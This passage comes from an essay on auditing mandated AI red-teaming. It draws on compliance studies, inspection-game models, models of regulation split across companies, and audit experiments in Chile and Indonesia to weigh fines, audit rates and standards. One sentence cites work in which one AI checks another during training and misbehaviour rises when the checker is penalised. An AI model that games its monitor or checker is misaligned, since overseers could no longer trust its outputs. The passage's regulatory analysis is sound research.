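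Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) describes how American law, in fields from environmental protection to health care, reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that it has "effective" internal compliance structures. The policy makes sense only if such structures reduce misconduct. Krawiec found little evidence that they do, and in her view a growing body of research suggests that they don't deter misconduct inside firms and may largely be window-dressing. Her article reviews other people's evidence and doesn't measure the effect of a particular mandate, so it can't establish how often compliance structures are just for show.

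An AI law could make the same mistake. Suppose, in the running example, that courts halved the damages owed by any developer with a red-team report on file. More developers would spend 1 million dollars on the exercise and file a report, because doing so would both satisfy the law and reduce what they might owe in future lawsuits. But they would have less reason to spend the other 9 million, because an accident would cost them less.

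Coglianese and Nash (2020), in *Compliance Management Systems*, review research on the internal systems that firms use to comply with the law, in fields including finance, aviation and workplace safety. They describe these systems as "checklist-like processes". On policy, they focus on the conditions under which the systems seem to work best and whether governments should require them. Their position is more cautious than Krawiec's, and more cautious than that of a government that assumes the systems work.

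Short and Toffel (2010) identify some of those conditions in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They followed a sample of American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised to police their own compliance. The promises were voluntary, so the study doesn't directly test mandates, but it does measure whether firms acted on a commitment they could have ignored. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

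The findings about threats and surveillance seem to conflict. Short and Toffel's explanation is that enforcement can support or undermine a firm's own sense that it ought to comply, and that a direct threat undermines it. But a plant that promises to reform under threat may only want the official to go away, and regulators don't choose which plants to threaten at random. Whichever explanation is right, the study doesn't support leaving firms alone. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

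Short and Toffel's earlier work examined a self-policing programme run by the federal Environmental Protection Agency. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), plants that joined had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators then paid them less attention. Short and Toffel found strong evidence of both effects at plants with clean records, but none at plants with a history of problems. So regulators seem to have reduced their scrutiny mainly where plants that promised to police themselves had fewer toxic releases, and they could do this because they had years of inspection results to go on.

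### Would these results carry over to AI?

In the more successful programmes, someone outside the firm could check whether the plan had changed anything. A California inspector could ask a machine operator whether he had received any training, and a resident near a chemical plant could look up its releases. Programmes achieved less where officials accepted a document or certificate as evidence. An AI regulator would need a similar way to check, such as interviews with the red team, access to its logs or a new attack on the model.

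Such visits are easier to arrange for leading AI developers because there are so few of them. California's agency reached little more than one workplace in a hundred each year, and these low average odds of inspection did much to weaken deterrence. A regulator responsible for ten or twenty companies could visit all of them. Inspecting them thoroughly would be harder, because an inspector can spot a missing saw guard in a moment, but an expert may need weeks to recognise that a developer tested its model with a poorly chosen set of attacks.

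Inspectors in California also knew roughly what to look for. Mendeloff and colleagues observe that safety professionals regard the required elements as obvious parts of a good safety programme, though surprisingly little good research confirms that they work. There is no similar agreement on what red-teaming should include. If a developer skipped a particular test, an AI inspector would have more trouble showing that the omission mattered, and the developer would have better grounds to contest a fine.

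Firms in these studies also had their own reasons to want the programme to succeed, because injuries raise an employer's insurance premiums and wasted chemicals cost money. AI developers have similar reasons to prevent some failures, since they lose sales if a model gives customers wrong answers. But if a model helps a stranger carry out an attack, the developer may suffer much less than the victims, so it has less reason to turn a required plan into real work. The results from pollution planning are therefore a better guide to a mandate's effect on everyday faults than to its effect on catastrophic misuse.

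Severe harm from AI is also too rare for anyone to repeat these evaluations. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten developers each have a 5 percent chance of a severe accident in any year, and that a mandate cuts the risk by a fifth. The expected number of accidents per decade falls from five to four, and chance alone produces larger swings than that. A researcher would need about 360 years of records from before the mandate, and as many from after it, for the expected drop to reach two standard errors, a common minimum for ruling out chance.

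Researchers could instead count more common events, such as the successful attacks that outsiders report after a release. There would be enough of these to compare years or developers, and they would probably show whether a red team had missed the easy flaws. But the relation between injuries and deaths in construction is uncertain, which is a reason not to treat these counts as a measure of catastrophic risk. A developer could remove hundreds of common flaws and improve its count every year, yet leave the one dangerous capability untested. The count would also depend on honest reporting, as it did in California, and a developer that logs every failure would look worse than one that logs few.

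## When does a random audit with a penalty make effort worth its cost?

A developer that cares only about money will run the serious red-team exercise if the thin one would cost it more in expected fines than it saves. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, applied economic analysis to law enforcement in general. In his account, the public decides how much to spend on police and courts, which helps determine the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and it also decides how severe the punishment is. For an audit of safety work, the developer does the work in earnest if

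a × d × F ≥ S

where a is the probability of an audit, d is the detection rate, F is the fine and S is what the developer saves by doing thin work.

In the running example, a thin exercise saves the developer 9 million dollars. Suppose the regulator audits one exercise in four and its auditors recognise a thin exercise 60 percent of the time. A developer that runs a thin exercise then has a 15 percent chance of paying the fine (0.25 × 0.6), so the fine must reach 9 / 0.15 = 60 million dollars to offset the saving. With a fine of 50 million, the expected penalty is 7.5 million and the developer still gains by doing thin work, while a fine of 70 million raises the expected penalty to 10.5 million, which is more than the developer saves.

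This calculation assumes that the developer gets no other benefit from earnest work and treats a 15 percent chance of losing 60 million dollars as equal to a certain loss of 9 million. A smaller penalty would be enough for managers who dislike risk. The calculation also leaves out false findings, which weaken the incentive because a developer that does the work properly might still be fined.

### How the required fine changes

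| Situation | Audit probability | Detection rate | Saving (millions) | Fine needed (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.25 | 0.6 | $9 | $60 |
| Audit of every exercise | 1 | 0.6 | $9 | $15 |
| Audit of one exercise in twenty | 0.05 | 0.6 | $9 | $300 |
| More skilled auditors | 0.25 | 0.9 | $9 | $40 |
| Less skilled auditors | 0.25 | 0.2 | $9 | $180 |
| Cheaper earnest work | 0.25 | 0.6 | $7 | $47 |

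The last row uses the earlier example of a required attack log that makes flaws cheaper to fix. A subsidy could do the same, but only if the developer had to run the earnest exercise to get it. Otherwise the regulator would need a way to check what it had paid for.

Because the first three terms multiply, a high value of one can make up for a low value of another, unless one of them is zero. An auditor who only confirms that a report exists will never recognise a thin exercise, so d is zero and no fine is large enough to motivate real effort.

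Raising the chance of an audit also costs the government far more than raising the fine. Suppose developers run twenty exercises a year and each audit costs 2 million dollars. Auditing a quarter of the exercises costs 10 million a year, while auditing one in twenty costs 2 million. A legislature can keep the expected penalty the same at the lower audit rate by raising the fine from 60 million to 300 million, at almost no cost. A government that wanted to save money would therefore keep raising the fine and cutting audits.

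It can't do this indefinitely. Statutes cap fines, and courts may hesitate to impose an enormous one for a badly run test that hurt nobody. If they do, the developer's chance of paying falls as the fine rises. Imposing the same very large fine for every shortfall would also remove the reason to avoid the worst shortfalls, because a developer that had already skipped one important test would face the same 300 million dollars if it skipped the rest.

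A company also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a start-up has 40 million dollars and faces a fine of 60 million. Its expected penalty is only 6 million, which is less than it saves by doing thin work. The regulator would have to audit 37.5 percent of its exercises to remove that advantage. If the start-up had 15 million dollars, the regulator would have to audit every exercise, and if it had less, even that wouldn't be enough unless the auditors got better at recognising thin work. A large company could use this limit to its advantage by putting its model in a subsidiary with few assets, if the law didn't let the regulator collect from the parent. Suspending a model's release may work better against firms with few assets, since they can still have a lot of future sales to lose.

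Deterring every developer from thin exercises may not be worth the cost. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that Becker counted the cost of fighting crime as well as the harm from crime, so the best policy leaves some crime. If the few remaining thin exercises are on low-risk models, the money for further audits may do more good elsewhere.

### Why choose the audits at random?

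Suppose the regulator announces that it will audit every fourth model a developer releases. The developer runs an earnest exercise on the fourth model and thin exercises on the other three, which saves it 27 million dollars without ever incurring a fine. If the regulator instead chooses at random, giving each exercise a one-in-four chance of an audit, it carries out the same number of audits on average, and a fine of just over 60 million dollars makes all four exercises worth doing in earnest.

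Auditing all four would also work, with a fine of only 15 million. But if the law already allows a fine of 60 million, three of those four audits add nothing to deterrence. The regulator needs an audit rate of S / (d × F), which is usually between zero and one. A lottery can give each exercise that chance of being audited, whereas under an announced schedule the chance for any single exercise is either zero or one.

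In an audit lottery, the developer must not learn whether it has been selected until it is too late to redo the exercise. A developer that has just been audited must stay in the draw, or it can safely put little effort into its next exercise. The regulator can give suspicious reports a higher chance of selection, but it shouldn't exempt any type of report. If it never audited reports of more than 200 pages, for example, developers would write long reports to avoid audits.

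### What if the regulator can stop auditing?

So far, the audit rate has been fixed. In practice, an agency may decide each year whether audits are worth the money, and developers may try to predict what it will do. Economists model this as an inspection game.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard inspection game, in which citizens decide whether to commit a crime and inspectors decide whether to check them. A citizen gains g from a crime but pays a larger penalty p if an inspector checks. An inspector pays k for each inspection and receives a larger reward r for each crime uncovered.

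If inspectors always checked, nobody would commit crimes, so the inspectors would spend k without catching anyone and would do better to stop. Citizens would then gain from committing crimes, which would make inspecting worthwhile again. Neither side can settle on a single choice, so the only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random.

Inspectors are willing to randomise only if inspecting and not inspecting have the same average payoff. If a share x of citizens commit crimes, an inspection earns x × r on average and costs k, so x must equal k/r. If inspectors check a share y of citizens, a crime earns g − y × p on average. Citizens are indifferent when this is zero, so y must equal g/p.

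The penalty appears only in the inspection rate. A higher penalty leads to fewer inspections and leaves the crime rate unchanged.

The same thing can happen with AI audits. Suppose the fine is still 60 million dollars and the detection rate is still 0.6, so a developer running a thin exercise expects to lose 36 million if audited. Suppose also that an audit costs the regulator 2 million dollars, and that auditing a thin exercise is worth 10 million to it on average, including the audits that miss the problem. In equilibrium, the regulator audits 25 percent of exercises (9/36), and 20 percent of exercises are thin (2/10).

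If the fine doubled to 120 million dollars and the regulator kept auditing a quarter of exercises, no developer would run a thin one. But the regulator would then gain nothing from its audits, so it would cut back until thin work was tempting again. The audit rate would fall to 12.5 percent, and 20 percent of exercises would still be thin. The larger fine would save the government money without making any model safer. Cheaper audits would improve safety, because only 10 percent of exercises would be thin if an audit cost 1 million dollars instead of 2 million.

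According to Ishikawa and Fontanari, Tsebelis used this game to illustrate a mistake he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, which is treating an opponent who reacts to your choices as a fixed part of the environment. The 60-million-dollar calculation contains this mistake if the regulator can change its audit rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar equilibrium for one AI system that checks another's answers during training. In that version, misbehaviour also becomes more common if the auditor is penalised for flagging good work.

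### Do higher fines work after all?

Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that penalties regain their effect in a more realistic version of the game, where limited numbers of citizens and inspectors imitate others instead of acting with perfect rationality. Each person compares their latest result with that of a randomly chosen peer. If the peer did better, the person may copy them, and the chance of copying grows with the difference between their results.

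In very large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the mixed equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually leads to either everyone committing crimes or nobody doing so. In simulations, high penalties made crime more likely to die out. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime also worked well, while intermediate ones worked worst. When inspectors were very rare compared with citizens, the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start rather than on the penalty.

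These results offer little reassurance about AI. There are only a few leading developers, and their lawyers can read the statute and work out the expected penalty without copying anyone. The simulated players also can't rediscover a strategy once everyone has abandoned it, so crime that dies out never returns. A real developer could go back to thin exercises as soon as it noticed that audits had stopped.

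A more dependable solution is for the regulator to commit to an audit rate in advance. If it must audit slightly more than a quarter of exercises whatever it expects to find, and the fine is 60 million dollars, every developer in the example does better by running the earnest exercise. The share of thin exercises falls from 20 percent to zero with almost the same number of audits. A fixed audit rate also makes higher fines effective again. At a rate of 20 percent, the fine has to reach 75 million dollars to make the earnest exercise worthwhile, so raising it from 60 million to 80 million would change what developers do.

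The standard game rewards inspectors for each crime they uncover but not for crimes they prevent. A regulator that cared about prevention would want to commit to auditing, but might find that commitment hard to keep. If the policy works, the agency will spend 10 million dollars a year on audits and find almost nothing wrong. Legislators looking for savings could easily conclude that the audits were a waste. A statute could guard against this by setting a minimum audit rate and reserving the money for it, and the agency could hold the random draw in public so that developers could see the audits were continuing. It would also help not to judge the agency by how many fines it issues.

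A committed regulator should still leave a margin for error, because at a fine of exactly 60 million dollars, a small overestimate of the detection rate reverses the result. If auditors recognise thin work only 50 percent of the time, the expected penalty is 7.5 million dollars and every developer in the example runs the thin exercise. A fine of 90 million dollars would still work with a detection rate as low as 40 percent.

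### Why a standard can also be a ceiling

Auditors need a standard for deciding whether an exercise passes. Once the developer has done enough to be sure of passing, a larger fine gives it no reason to do more.

Khan and Wright (2022), in *Disinformation, Stochastic Harm, and Costly Effort*, prove this for social media platforms that have to limit disinformation. In their model, a regulator audits a platform's effort with probability r and fines it F if it fails. The platform's payoff from effort e is

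−c(e) − r × P(e) × F

where c(e) is the cost of effort and P(e) is the probability of failing an audit. They call effort adequate if the platform is certain to pass, so that P(e) is zero. The fine is then multiplied by zero, and only the cost remains. Of any two adequate levels of effort, the platform prefers the cheaper one. So no fine, however large, can make it do more than the lowest adequate level.

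The proof requires only that more effort costs more and that the platform can be sure of passing, so it applies equally to red-teaming. Suppose auditors pass any exercise that costs at least 5 million dollars and follows an approved plan, and meeting this standard costs the developer 4 million more than the thin exercise. If the audit probability and detection rate are the same as before, a fine of about 27 million is enough to make the developer spend 5 million, but even a fine of 600 million won't make it spend the full 10 million.

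If the standard is set at the best level for society and everyone complies, the ceiling does no harm. But Khan and Wright show that even a regulator that knew how effort reduces the risk, and how much damage an accident would do, couldn't always choose the right standard without also knowing the platform's costs. For red-teaming, the developer usually knows its own costs much better than the regulator does.

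A standard can also get weaker over time. Khan and Wright point out that people who spread disinformation learn to get around published rules, so complying with the same rule takes less and less useful effort. A published list of attacks for red-teamers would probably have the same problem, because a developer could train its model to resist those attacks while outsiders invented new ones.

In an extension of the model, the standard falls gradually in quiet periods and jumps to a stricter level after a harmful event, as happened when the public demanded more moderation after the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. This gives the platform a reason to exceed the current standard, because extra effort makes a harmful event, and therefore stricter rules, less likely. Its best strategy is to keep its effort constant, even while the official requirement falls below that level.

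But the threat of stricter rules produces the best level of effort only if those rules would be excessive, because a platform already working at that level would lose nothing if an accident led the regulator to require it. Khan and Wright don't recommend this as a policy, and excessive rules would waste money after every accident. In AI, the prospect of strict laws after a disaster may still give developers some reason to do more than current laws require, though a single developer bears only part of the cost of new rules that cover the whole industry.

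The ceiling is less rigid when developers don't know exactly what will pass, and Khan and Wright acknowledge that real platforms can't be sure how an audit will turn out. Suppose an exercise costing 5 million dollars has a 10 percent chance of failing an audit, and one costing 6 million has a 2 percent chance. If auditors check one exercise in four and the fine for failing is 60 million, the extra million reduces the expected fine by 1.2 million, so it is worth spending. If the fine were 40 million, it wouldn't be. A vague standard, such as the "good faith and reasonable effort" in the Massachusetts rules on toxic chemicals, could therefore get more work out of a cautious developer than a precise standard would. But the developer might spend the extra money on whatever impresses auditors.

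### What if the standard covers only one company?

A hospital may buy software from a small company that built it on a large developer's general-purpose model. Both companies can make the product safer. If the law sets a minimum for only one of them, the other may respond by doing less.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this situation. The regulator announces minimum safety levels, and the two companies agree on how to divide the revenue. The general-purpose developer then brings the model up to some level of safety, and the specialist can add more before selling the product. Revenue rises in proportion to the safety of the final product. Each company's cost rises with the square of what it contributes, so doubling the contribution quadruples the cost.

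In the simplest example, the price of a unit of safety and both cost parameters all equal one. If the companies split the revenue evenly, the model's equations give the following results.

| Minimum level of safety | Developer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Safety of final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
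| 0.40 for the final product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 for the final product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer's model and 1.00 for the final product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives. If the developer contributed nothing, the final product would reach only 0.25 and bring in half as much revenue. If the law sets a minimum of 0.40 for the final product, the developer can contribute nothing and rely on the specialist to reach that level, because the specialist must comply and still makes a small profit. The developer loses some revenue but saves more in costs, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule.

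If the two companies split the revenue evenly, the equations imply that any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a minimum somewhat above 0.50 makes the product safer but leaves the specialist with little or no profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum backfires in every version of this one-attribute game with quadratic costs, as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. They also simulate a game in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. In an example with three specialists, setting a minimum only for the specialists made two of the three products less safe.

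Regulating both companies avoids the problem. In the last row of the table, the final product is twice as safe as without regulation, and both companies earn more. The law lets each company rely on the other to do its part. A private promise couldn't have achieved this, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would have earned more by adding only 0.25.

A rule is weak here if it requires no more safety than the companies would have reached without it. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in which Laufer explains the research, compares such a rule to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers. Laufer stresses that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether governments should use audits, liability or taxes.

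### A model in which weak rules don't backfire

Nikita Tsoy finds no such effect in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, where one provider sells access to its model to several competing companies. The provider invests in safety first, then bargains with each company over the fee. Each company can then do more safety training before it competes for customers. A minimum safety level for these companies' products never reduces anyone's investment. It changes nothing if it is lower than the level they would choose anyway, and it makes the products safer if it is higher. A minimum for the provider alone also never lowers total safety investment.

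Tsoy attributes the difference to the quadratic costs in the earlier model by Laufer and colleagues and its lack of detailed competition and bargaining. The costs determine how a specialist reacts when the developer does less. Suppose a product reaches 10 units of safety, 6 from the developer and 4 from the specialist. In the earlier model, if the developer cuts its contribution to 3, the specialist still adds 4 and the product reaches only 7. A legal minimum of 9 would make the specialist add 6, which gives the developer a new opportunity to save money. In Tsoy's model, each additional unit of safety training costs the same and brings a smaller benefit than the last, so companies aim for a particular total. The specialist would bring the product back up to 10 without any law, so a minimum of 9 gives the developer no new reason to cut back.

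A developer's incentive to invest in safety also depends on when the companies bargain. Laufer and colleagues assume that the companies divide the revenue before anyone invests, so a developer that does more safety work can't ask for a larger share afterwards. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider negotiates its fee after investing. When the law demands safer products, a safer model saves its customers more money, and the provider can charge them for part of that saving.

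It isn't obvious which assumptions fit AI better. Tsoy restricts his analysis to everyday errors that companies can reduce by collecting more data, and excludes catastrophic risks. A company could plausibly make up for a provider's neglect of those errors. But a small software company may lack both the access and the expertise to do the same for a dangerous capability in the underlying model.

Both models assume perfect enforcement. Laufer and colleagues treat the minimum as something companies cannot go below, and Tsoy explicitly assumes accurate enough audits and large enough fines. So neither model shows what happens when a company can meet the standard on paper with a superficial exercise.

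Weak enforcement could make the problem in the first model worse. Suppose the developer expects the specialist to obey the 0.49 minimum and contributes nothing, but the specialist has little chance of an audit and ignores the rule. The specialist adds its usual 0.25, and the product is half as safe as it would have been without the law. If the developer had known that nobody would enforce the rule, it would have kept contributing 0.25. Thousands of companies may also be building products on a few general-purpose models, so a regulator with a fixed budget could give each company only a small chance of an audit. It could audit the general-purpose developers much more often for the same money.

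## What have field experiments with audits and inspections found?

The RAND study of California's safety rule couldn't rule out that some of the improvement after citations would have happened anyway. A field experiment avoids this problem by assigning the extra inspections at random. Two large experiments, on fish sellers in Chile and village road builders in Indonesia, also measured misconduct independently of the inspectors' reports.

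The two experiments mostly compare more inspection with less, or one inspection schedule with another. Neither is about AI, and neither directly compares an audit with a mandate. The Indonesian experiment comes closest to comparing the two, because it also tried to strengthen a reporting duty that every village already had.

### Illegal fish in Chilean markets

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) describe a trial they ran with the national fisheries agency, Sernapesca, during the 2015 ban.

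Vendors sell hake in outdoor markets and move between neighbourhoods in fixed groups called circuits. A circuit might set up in one place on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays. The trial covered 106 circuits serving 280 markets. The researchers randomly assigned 83 circuits to inspections and 23 to none. Inspections followed a predictable schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine, in 39 circuits and an unpredictable one in 44. The researchers planned one visit a week for 49 of the inspected circuits and two for the other 34. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. In some neighbourhoods, Sernapesca also used letters, flyers and posters to ask people not to eat hake that month.

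Because vendors hide illegal fish from inspectors, the researchers measured success using 29 mystery shoppers rather than inspection records. The shoppers looked like ordinary customers and asked for hake even when none was on display. They made about 900 visits to stalls during the ban, without knowing which markets were due for inspections. The inspectors didn't know about the study.

The shoppers found that some vendors kept hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to people who asked, while others put it on ice and claimed that it dated from August, before the ban. Selling frozen hake was illegal too, but inspectors were more lenient about it. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh.

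Before the inspections began, about 43 percent of vendors in the uninspected markets sold hake. Sales then fell everywhere, but the share of stalls displaying fresh hake fell by 17.8 percentage points more in circuits assigned to inspections alone than in uninspected ones. When Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also counted hidden and frozen hake, the additional fall was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. An agency that counted only the fish on display would have overestimated the effect of its inspections.

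### Predictable and unpredictable visits

Unpredictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling any hake, including hidden and frozen fish, by 19.2 percentage points. Predictable ones reduced it by 6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the two schedules had worked equally well, chance would produce a gap this large less than 4 percent of the time. Judging by the inspectors' logs, stalls received a similar number of visits on both schedules, averaging about 2.7 per circuit on the unpredictable one and 2.4 on the predictable one, so the number of visits doesn't explain the difference.

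Vendors seem to have moved their illegal sales to times and places where they didn't expect an inspector. In the second half of the month, vendors who had met inspectors on several different weekdays reduced their hake sales by 9 points more than vendors who had met them at only one market, always on the same weekday. A given vendor also sold more hake at markets where she hadn't met an inspector, and was less likely to hide or freeze it there. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because Sernapesca's staff chose which market in a circuit to visit, partly for convenience. A developer that knew the regulator audited only every fourth model would similarly shift its violations to the models it didn't expect to be audited.

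The trial's logs show no visits to 31 percent of the circuits assigned to inspections, although inspectors may have failed to record some visits. Inspectors also visited a few circuits that should have had no inspections. Both departures from the plan make inspections look less effective than they would have been if inspectors had followed it.

### Why more frequent visits didn't help

Circuits assigned to one visit a week reduced their hake sales by 16.2 points, and those assigned to two by only 7. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), so Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's conclusion that the higher frequency "backfired" is too strong. But judging by the logs, the high-frequency circuits received about three times as many visits as the others (4.1 on average against 1.4), and there was no sign in the trial that the additional visits reduced sales further.

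The paper's explanation is that a visit teaches a vendor two things. She learns that inspections are more likely than she thought, which deters her, but she also learns how inspectors search. In the model, a vendor gains v from selling hake and pays a fine Ω if an inspector catches her. She believes that the probability of a visit is θ. Hiding or freezing the fish costs her c and lets her escape the fine with probability g, which rises with the number of visits she has experienced. Her expected payoffs are

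- v − θΩ if she sells openly
- v − θΩ(1 − g) − c if she hides or freezes the fish
- 0 if she doesn't sell

The paper's simulations use a fine of 18, a cost of 0.1 and an average gain of 1. At these values, open selling stops being worthwhile when the vendor thinks the chance of a visit is above 1/18, or 5.6 percent. A vendor who has learned every trick from her experience with inspectors escapes the fine 70 percent of the time, so selling remains worthwhile until she thinks the chance has reached 0.9/(18 × 0.3), or 16.7 percent, which is three times as high.

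In the model's simulations, frequent inspections reduce sales faster than infrequent ones at first, do worse between roughly the 12th and 24th periods, and then do better again because vendors eventually have no new ways to evade inspectors left to learn.

The pattern in the Chilean markets fits this explanation. The two inspection frequencies had similar effects early in the month, but by the end, vendors who had received more visits were selling more hake. Almost 70 percent of the stalls still selling it in inspected areas were then hiding or freezing it, and after a fourth visit nearly all were. Once the inspections had started, shoppers found no hidden or frozen hake in uninspected markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected one. However, the researchers hadn't specified their tests of the learning model in advance. Vendors who keep selling after four visits are also probably unusually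 determined, so learning may not account for all of the increase.

More frequent audits may lower the detection rate. Suppose the regulator in the running example audits half of all red-team exercises instead of a quarter, but developers learn what auditors look for and the detection rate falls from 0.6 to 0.3. With a fine of 60 million dollars, the expected penalty stays at 9 million dollars while the cost of auditing doubles. In Chile, inspectors found illegal hake at 11 percent of stalls, about a third of the rate that mystery shoppers found. The gap suggests a low detection rate, though some vendors may have stopped selling on days when they expected a visit.

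An agency could also respond by changing how it inspects. Sernapesca's inspectors could have opened every cooler and fined vendors for frozen hake, but the trial didn't test this. AI developers will probably learn to get around an auditor who always asks for the same logs and runs the same attacks, even if the audits are unannounced.

### Should scarce audits be spread evenly?

The same model implies that an agency with few inspectors may do better to concentrate its visits. Suppose a circuit has two markets, and experienced vendors stop selling in a market only if the chance of a visit there is above 16.7 percent. If the agency's chances of visiting the two markets can total only 20 percent, giving each market 10 percent would deter nobody in the long run. Putting the whole 20 percent into one market would stop sales there but not in the other. With a total of at least 33.4 percent, the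 agency would do better to divide its visits equally and stop sales in both.

The trial didn't test this, but the same arithmetic applies to AI audits. In the running example, a fine of 60 million dollars deters developers only if the regulator audits at least 25 percent of exercises. If it could audit only 10 percent and spread those audits evenly, it would deter nobody in the example. It could instead audit only the 40 percent of exercises on the most dangerous models, which would let it check 25 percent of those. Developers would then have no reason to do earnest work on the rest, so the regulator would need to know fairly well which models were dangerous.

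### What the Chilean inspections cost

| Strategy | Reduction in stalls selling hake (points) | Programme cost | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable visits | 19.2 | $69,190 | $4.51 |
| Predictable visits | 6.0 | $62,900 | $13.11 |
| Low frequency | 16.2 | $53,476 | $4.13 |
| High frequency | 7.0 | $99,614 | $17.79 |
| Information campaign | 13 | $16,214 | $4.98 |

The unpredictable schedule cost 10 percent more than the predictable one because Sernapesca had to keep inspectors on call for longer, but it was still much cheaper per fish. The last column depends on the estimated reductions, so its comparison between high and low frequency is as uncertain as before.

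The government chose to expand the information campaign rather than the inspections, partly because it expected vendors to find new ways around inspectors. In areas with only the campaign, shoppers found no vendors hiding or freezing hake. Chilean shoppers only had to know the month and recognise the fish. AI customers are in a worse position because they often can't tell superficial safety work from serious work.

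A month is also a short time to judge an inspection programme. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite an Indian scheme for monitoring and punishing delinquent nurses, which worked at first but had no effect after 18 months because health officials had undermined it. Their own estimates may still change, since Gonzalez Lira's CV (2024) lists the paper as under revision for a journal.

### Audits of Indonesian village roads

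In Chile, even the most frequently inspected vendors received no visit on most market days. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested what happens when an audit is certain. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build a road with a government grant, typically worth about $8,800. In each village, an elected team bought the sand, rocks and gravel and hired the workers. Team members could steal by billing for materials that never arrived or for work that villagers had done unpaid.

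Government auditors normally examined about 4 percent of these projects. Olken selected 283 villages by lottery, and they learned before construction began that they would certainly be audited. The lottery selected whole subdistricts because officials in an unselected village might otherwise have expected auditors visiting a neighbouring village to come to theirs.

To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each road and calculated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of the road with the amount the village claimed to have spent. Some material is always lost during construction, so his team also built four short test roads with known quantities of material to measure this loss.

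In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7 percent of reported road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that expected an audit. When Olken included smaller works such as culverts, the shares were 29.1 and 19.9 percent. He puts the effect at about eight percentage points, or around 700 dollars of a typical grant. In one version of the analysis, which effectively excluded some areas, the estimate for roads alone dropped to 4.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate that included smaller works stayed close to nine points in every version. According to the abstract of the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, the saving was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective.

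The threat of an audit seems to have caused the improvement, rather than corrections the auditors required. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits. In the first round, during construction, auditors had visited only one village in each selected subdistrict, mainly to prove that the threat was real. Those villages did no better than the others still waiting to be audited. An AI regulator could similarly use a few early audits to convince every developer that it would carry out the audits it threatened.

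### Certain audits and uncertain penalties

Olken raised the probability of an audit about 25-fold, but about 20 percent of the money was still missing. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90 percent of villages, though most of the problems were procedural. Half of the villages hadn't kept their daily accounts properly, 38 percent hadn't followed the purchasing rules, and 17 percent lacked receipts. A missing receipt for 300 sacks of cement is suspicious, but it doesn't prove theft.

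Village officials were rarely prosecuted. They mainly risked having the auditors read out their findings at a public meeting, being told to return the money, or losing the next election. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken's estimates suggest that only about 6 percent of spending was missing in those villages when they expected an audit. This fits the prediction that audits work better when the penalty is larger, though villages close to an election may differ in other ways.

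The paperwork did contain useful information. Villages that scored one standard deviation higher on the auditors' administrative checklist had 5.5 points less missing spending, while the auditors' scores for the road's physical condition had no clear relation to missing money. Missing documents were a poor guide to safety in California, but the Indonesian auditors cross-checked the financial records for irregularities as well as confirming that documents existed. An AI auditor could likewise learn more by comparing a red-team report with invoices, computer logs and repair records than by reading the report alone. But these records might only justify suspicion, which would give a developer little reason to fear a penalty if the law punishes only proven neglect.

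### Where the misconduct moved

The auditors checked accounts and inspected roads, but didn't check whether workers were related to the people in charge. About 30 percent of surveyed households had a member who worked for pay on the road. In audited villages, such work became 8 percentage points more likely for relatives of village officials and 14 points more likely for relatives of the project's head.

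Officials may have given jobs to their families because stealing had become riskier, or because they wanted workers they could trust when the road was going to be inspected. Olken leans towards the first explanation. If trust were the reason, audits should also have led to more jobs for people with many social connections, but he found no significant increase for them. Relatives of officials were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. He considers this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

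Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak mention a similar response by companies in Ecuador. When the tax authority got better information about their revenue, they reported higher costs and paid the same total tax. Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning about unmeasured work therefore applies to audits as well as mandates. A developer facing audits of its red-teaming could pay for better attackers by cutting back on monitoring after release. The regulator would then need a measure of safety that doesn't depend on the activity it audits.

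### A required meeting compared with an audit

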